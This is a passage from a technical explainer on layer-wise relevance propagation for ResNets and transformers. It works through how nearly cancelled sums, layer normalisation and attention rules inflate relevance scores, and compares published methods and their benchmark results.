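If the two branches have values u = 10 and v = −9.9 and the relevance of their sum is 1, they receive 100 and −99, the same shares as the inputs of the example neuron. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) identify such cancellation as a source of numerical instability in transformers, whose activation functions can output negative values. In their example, one branch holds e^a and the other 1 − e^a, so the sum is always 1. With a = 5 and relevance 1, the shares are about 148 and −147.

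As in an ordinary layer, a small sum does harm only if another rule in the network keeps its relevance from shrinking with it. To limit the shares, Chefer and colleagues rescale whole branches. Let U and V be the total relevances that the basic rule gives the two branches, and T the total before the split. They multiply every relevance in the first branch by

|U| / (|U| + |V|) · T / U

and treat the second branch the same way, with V in place of U. For a single sum with shares of 100 and −99, this gives 0.503 and 0.497, the same as dividing by absolute values, so the second branch loses its negative sign.

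With more than one sum, the rescaling may have no effect. Suppose the two branches hold 10 and −9.9 at one position and −9.9 and 10 at another, and each position has relevance 1. The first branch then has relevances of 100 and −99, and the second has −99 and 100. Both branch totals are 1 and T is 2, so the multiplier is 1 and all four inflated values remain. Chefer and colleagues prove that each branch's total stays between zero and T, but this does not limit individual values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* cites observations of numerical instability and leaves the method out of its comparison because the method enforces conservation only through this later rescaling.

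Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, apply absolute values to every sum separately:

R(u) = |u| / (|u| + |v|) · R

The example branches receive 0.503 and 0.497 wherever they occur. Otsuki and colleagues use the z-plus rule in the other layers, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel in any denominator in the network. This also rules out the zero denominators that the gamma rule can produce in ResNets.

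The method was tested with ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The test added pixels to a blank image in order of relevance, then removed pixels from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the class probability curve for adding pixels minus the area under the curve for removing them. The method scored 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer, and 0.011 for standard LRP.

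The absolute values probably explain only a small part of this lead. A version that sent half of the relevance to each branch scored 0.517, and no version in the comparison used signed shares. Rounding made a larger difference. Otsuki and colleagues round the final relevances to eight levels because the heatmaps otherwise concentrate too much on irrelevant regions, and in a separate test this raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Rounding never reverses the order of two pixels, and the score depends only on their order, so this gain must come from how the test ordered pixels with equal relevance.

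Many transformers contain another addition, before the first block. They add a vector that encodes a token's position to the vector that encodes its meaning, where a token is a word, part of a word or an image patch. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods violate conservation by ignoring the position's share. They divide each component's relevance between position P and meaning E with the epsilon rule:

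R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R

If P is 0.5, E is −0.49 and ε is negligible, a relevance of 1 splits into 50 and −49. Bakish and colleagues then add up only the positive relevances of each token, which drops the −49, so the component counts as 50 instead of 1. Their printed formula also leaves out the sign of ε, so a slightly negative sum could make the denominator zero. They still report clear improvements on text and images over the rules they build on, which come from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024).

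### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation keeps activations in a standard range. It subtracts the mean m of a vector from each component and divides by the standard deviation:

y_i = (x_i − m) / √(s² + κ)

Here s² is the variance of the components and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer usually then applies a learned scale and shift.

Gradient × input fails at this layer for a reason that has nothing to do with small denominators. Suppose κ is zero and the inputs affect the explained output S only through this layer. Multiplying all inputs by a positive number a multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by a as well, so the normalised values and S stay the same. The derivative of S with respect to a is therefore zero. By the chain rule, its value at a = 1 is

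dS/da = Σ_i x_i · ∂S/∂x_i = 0

The terms of this sum are the gradient × input relevances. They add up to zero whatever the output is.

The proof also covers RMSNorm, a simpler version that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. With inputs of 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54 and the first normalised value is 0.849. If this value is the explained output, gradient × input assigns 0.543 to the first input and −0.543 to the second. The second input's score is negative because raising that input would increase the divisor and so lower the output.

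Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) call this effect relevance collapse in *XAI for Transformers*. They prove that with a non-zero κ the inputs together keep the fraction κ / (s² + κ) of the relevance. For κ = 10^-5 and a variance s² of 1, this is 0.001%. A stabiliser in the LRP rule would not restore the rest. If a program later scales the finished heatmap to add up to 1, the collapse can also make it divide by a total near zero.

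Ali and colleagues solve the problem by treating the divisor √(s² + κ) as a constant. In the RMSNorm example, the first input then receives the full 0.849 and the second receives nothing. Layer normalisation becomes an ordinary weighted sum, to which they apply the basic rule:

R(i←j) = x_i · (1[i = j] − 1/N) / (x_j − m) · R_j

N is the number of values averaged, and 1[i = j] is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise. The divisor no longer appears, but the denominator x_j − m is small for any component close to the mean. If x_j is 10, the mean m is 9.9 and N is large, that component receives about 100 times R_j, and the others together receive about −99 times R_j.

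In practice, Ali and colleagues avoid this division by computing gradient × input while blocking the derivative through the divisor with PyTorch's "detach" command. The relevance R_j is then proportional to x_j − m, so the small difference cancels out of the formula. They checked the totals on two transformers, one for film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With their rules for normalisation and attention, the relevances added up to the output apart from small deviations, which they attribute to biases. Without these rules, the totals of gradient × input were far off, and for the digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

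AttnLRP uses an identity rule for the division in normalisation, which passes the relevance of each normalised value unchanged to the value before the division. Treating the divisor as a constant gives the same result, because each normalised value then has only one contribution. Subtracting the mean, however, gives each result a contribution from every component, because the mean depends on all of them.

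Passing relevance unchanged through the subtraction as well can produce very large relevances at a residual connection whose branches nearly cancel. Suppose the two branches hold 10 and −9.9, the mean of the vector is 2.1 and the standard deviation is 1. The normalised value is (0.1 − 2.1)/1 = −2, and with a derivative of 1 its relevance is also −2. If all of this goes to the sum of 0.1, the branches receive −200 and 198. If the program treats the subtraction as a weighted sum, this normalised value passes only about 0.1 to the residual sum, and the branches receive 10 and −9.9. A learned shift after the division can cause the same problem, because it too can give relevance to a component whose activation is close to zero. RMSNorm, which the Llama language models use, has neither a mean to subtract nor a shift, so the identity rule is safe there.

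### Attention weights and values

In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens. The layer computes three vectors for every token, called its query, key and value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key, divided by a constant, gives a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits Z_i into positive attention weights A_i that add up to 1. The weights determine how much of each token's value goes into the result, so one component of the output is

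O = Σ_i A_i V_i

Attention weights are positive, but the values can have either sign. With two weights of 0.5 and values of 20 and −19.8, the contributions are 10 and −9.9, which sum to an output of 0.1.

The simplest treatment, from Ali and colleagues, holds the attention weights constant. Attention is then a linear layer with input-dependent weights, and the basic rule sends all relevance to the values. For a relevance of 1, the example values receive 100 and −99. Queries and keys receive none, so the explanation covers how each token's value contributed to the output but not why the token received its attention weight.

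AttnLRP gives half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write the rule with its stabiliser:

R(A_i) = R(V_i) = A_i V_i / (2O + ε · sign(O)) · R

Without ε, the example values receive 50 and −49.5, and the attention weights receive the same amounts. The absolute relevances add up to 199, so splitting the relevance does not reduce the inflation. The factor 2 multiplies O but not ε, so a given ε is half as large relative to the term it is added to as in the ordinary epsilon rule. With ε = 0.1, AttnLRP keeps two thirds of the relevance at this output, while the ordinary rule would keep half. Achtibat and colleagues usually set ε to 10^-6, which is too small to matter here.

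The relevance of the attention weights must then pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses

R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i · Σ_k R(A_k))

This formula has no denominator and needs no ε. It comes from multiplying each logit by the derivative of a weight A_k and dividing by A_k, which can be extremely small. The derivative contains A_k as a factor, so the division cancels. Forcing exact conservation would instead require dividing by

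A_k · (Z_k − Σ_i A_i Z_i)

The bracket is the difference between a logit and the weighted average of all logits, and it can be zero. According to Achtibat and colleagues, two earlier applications of LRP to attention could become numerically unstable in the softmax.

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance locally, although You et al. describe the method's rules as doing so. If all logits are zero, the softmax weights are equal and positive, but the logits receive no relevance. *A Close Look* compares the missing relevance to the share that a bias absorbs, since the softmax produces weights even when its inputs are zero.

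Another weakness of the rule is that adding the same number to every logit alters the relevances, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. For example, two tokens could have equal weights, with a relevance of 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second.

| Logits | Attention weights | Relevance of the logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 |
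| 100 and 100 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 and −50 |

Adding a fixed vector to every key would cause such a shift. The large values in the last row come from multiplying by the logits, although they look like the result of a nearly cancelled sum.

AttnLRP divides each logit's relevance equally between query and key. The logit Z_i is a sum of products and can be close to zero, and the denominator is twice this sum plus a signed ε. A small denominator does little harm here because the relevance R(Z_i) already contains Z_i as a factor.

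### Computing the rules without division

*A Close Look* proves that a modified gradient × input reproduces both AttnLRP and the constant-attention rule. For the half-and-half split, the program computes each product as the sum of two equal halves and blocks the derivative through one of them. This halves each factor's derivative without changing the output. The softmax rule needs no change because it is already gradient × input. On BERT-base, this method was 1.8 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that calculates the relevances explicitly, and on Llama-3.2-1B it was about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast.

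Without the explicit divisions, a cancelled residual sum or attention output can't produce a huge quotient. The relevances can still be large if the modified derivatives or the logits are large. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of LRP to measure how strongly each input affects a forecasting model. It averages the absolute relevances over many samples, so positive and negative extremes would not offset each other in the final score.

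Allouche and Keshet also adopt AttnLRP's rules for their multimodal models. They contrast LRP, which preserves total relevance, with gradients, which can shrink or explode with depth. However, conserving the total does not limit the size of individual relevances.

### Text and images

The epsilon rule is the usual choice for the linear layers of language models. *A Close Look* notes that it works well for text, whereas other rules suit vision models better, especially in convolutional layers. One likely reason is that a text heatmap shows a single number per token, which sums the relevances of hundreds of vector components. Noise with opposite signs partly cancels in this sum. An image heatmap may show individual pixels, where the noise remains visible.

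Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and their first layer often works like a convolution that converts each patch into a vector. Gradients are noisy in these models, a problem Achtibat and colleagues specifically set out to solve. The gamma rule can reduce the noise, but the inputs and outputs of a transformer's linear layers often include negative values, so only the generalised version reliably avoids zero denominators.

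### Tests of the transformer rules

Ali and colleagues tested their two rules separately and together on nine datasets of texts, molecules and digits. They started with an empty input, added the most relevant parts first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. Compared with gradient × input, the normalisation rule raised this area by 0.049 on average, the attention rule by 0.009, and both together by 0.055. For film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, the areas were 0.847 for gradient × input, 0.855 with the attention rule, 0.907 with the normalisation rule and 0.908 with both. None of the four versions divides by a nearly cancelled sum, so the improvement comes mainly from preventing the collapse at layer normalisation.

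*AttnLRP* (2024) covers the language models Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 as well as vision transformers, and reports more faithful explanations than the alternatives. A later comparison in *A Close Look*, which shares two authors with *AttnLRP*, reports more mixed results. It uses 29,000 English sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The researchers explained the difference between the two verb forms' scores and checked whether the relevance was on the verb's subject, which they had identified with a grammar parser. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens.

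| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
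| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit splits the final score among the outputs of the attention and fully connected blocks. It traces the attention outputs back to the tokens, treating the attention weights as constants, but does not trace relevance through the fully connected blocks. ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was best on Llama. The researchers could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family.

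Both versions of LRP in this test use the modified gradient × input, so the differences between the first two rows and the fifth come from the rules for normalisation and attention, not from a stabiliser. On Llama-3.2-1B, holding the divisor and the attention weights constant raised the score from 0.365 to 0.690, and AttnLRP's treatment of attention raised it to 0.884. The researchers used double precision for most models and a 16-bit format for the largest Llama model, and found that precision had almost no effect on the scores.

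You et al. compared the attention rules with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and records the change in the output. They begin with a product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies the first two inputs first, AttnLRP's equal split assigns 6 to each of them and 12 to the third. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 for every input in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. This discrepancy cannot come from cancellation because the example contains no sums.

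You and colleagues found the same dependence in a small attention network without a softmax, which classified 85% of handwritten digits correctly. Two versions of the network computed the same function but multiplied the matrices in a different order. The AttnLRP relevances of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. You and colleagues did not measure cancellation, but it may have added to the disagreement because matrix products contain sums.

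They then used BERT to classify film reviews. The perturbation score in the next table is the average output when the least relevant words are removed first, minus the average output when the most relevant words are removed first.

| Dataset and rule | Correlation with leave-one-out | Perturbation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 |
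| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, constant attention | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Constant attention agreed much better with leave-one-out on SST than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP had a slightly better perturbation score. Replacing AttnLRP's rule in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers, and the gains on SST peaked around layers 6 and 10 of 12.

You et al. attribute the gap in agreement with leave-one-out to the softmax. Its rule is based on the local derivative, which can miss the effect of removing a token. For example, when the logits are large but similar, the attention looks evenly spread, yet removing one token could change it considerably. The comparison does not completely isolate the softmax, because treating attention as constant also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. But both rules divide by the same attention output O, so a small O alone would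 not explain why one agrees better with leave-one-out.

Cancellation could still affect the reported correlations. You et al. scaled every heatmap to add up to 1 before comparing it with leave-one-out. Dividing by a positive total does not change a correlation, however small the total is, but dividing by a negative total reverses the correlation's sign. If positive and negative relevances nearly cancel over a whole sentence, a slight change in one of them could flip the sign of the total and turn a correlation of 0.5 into −0.5.
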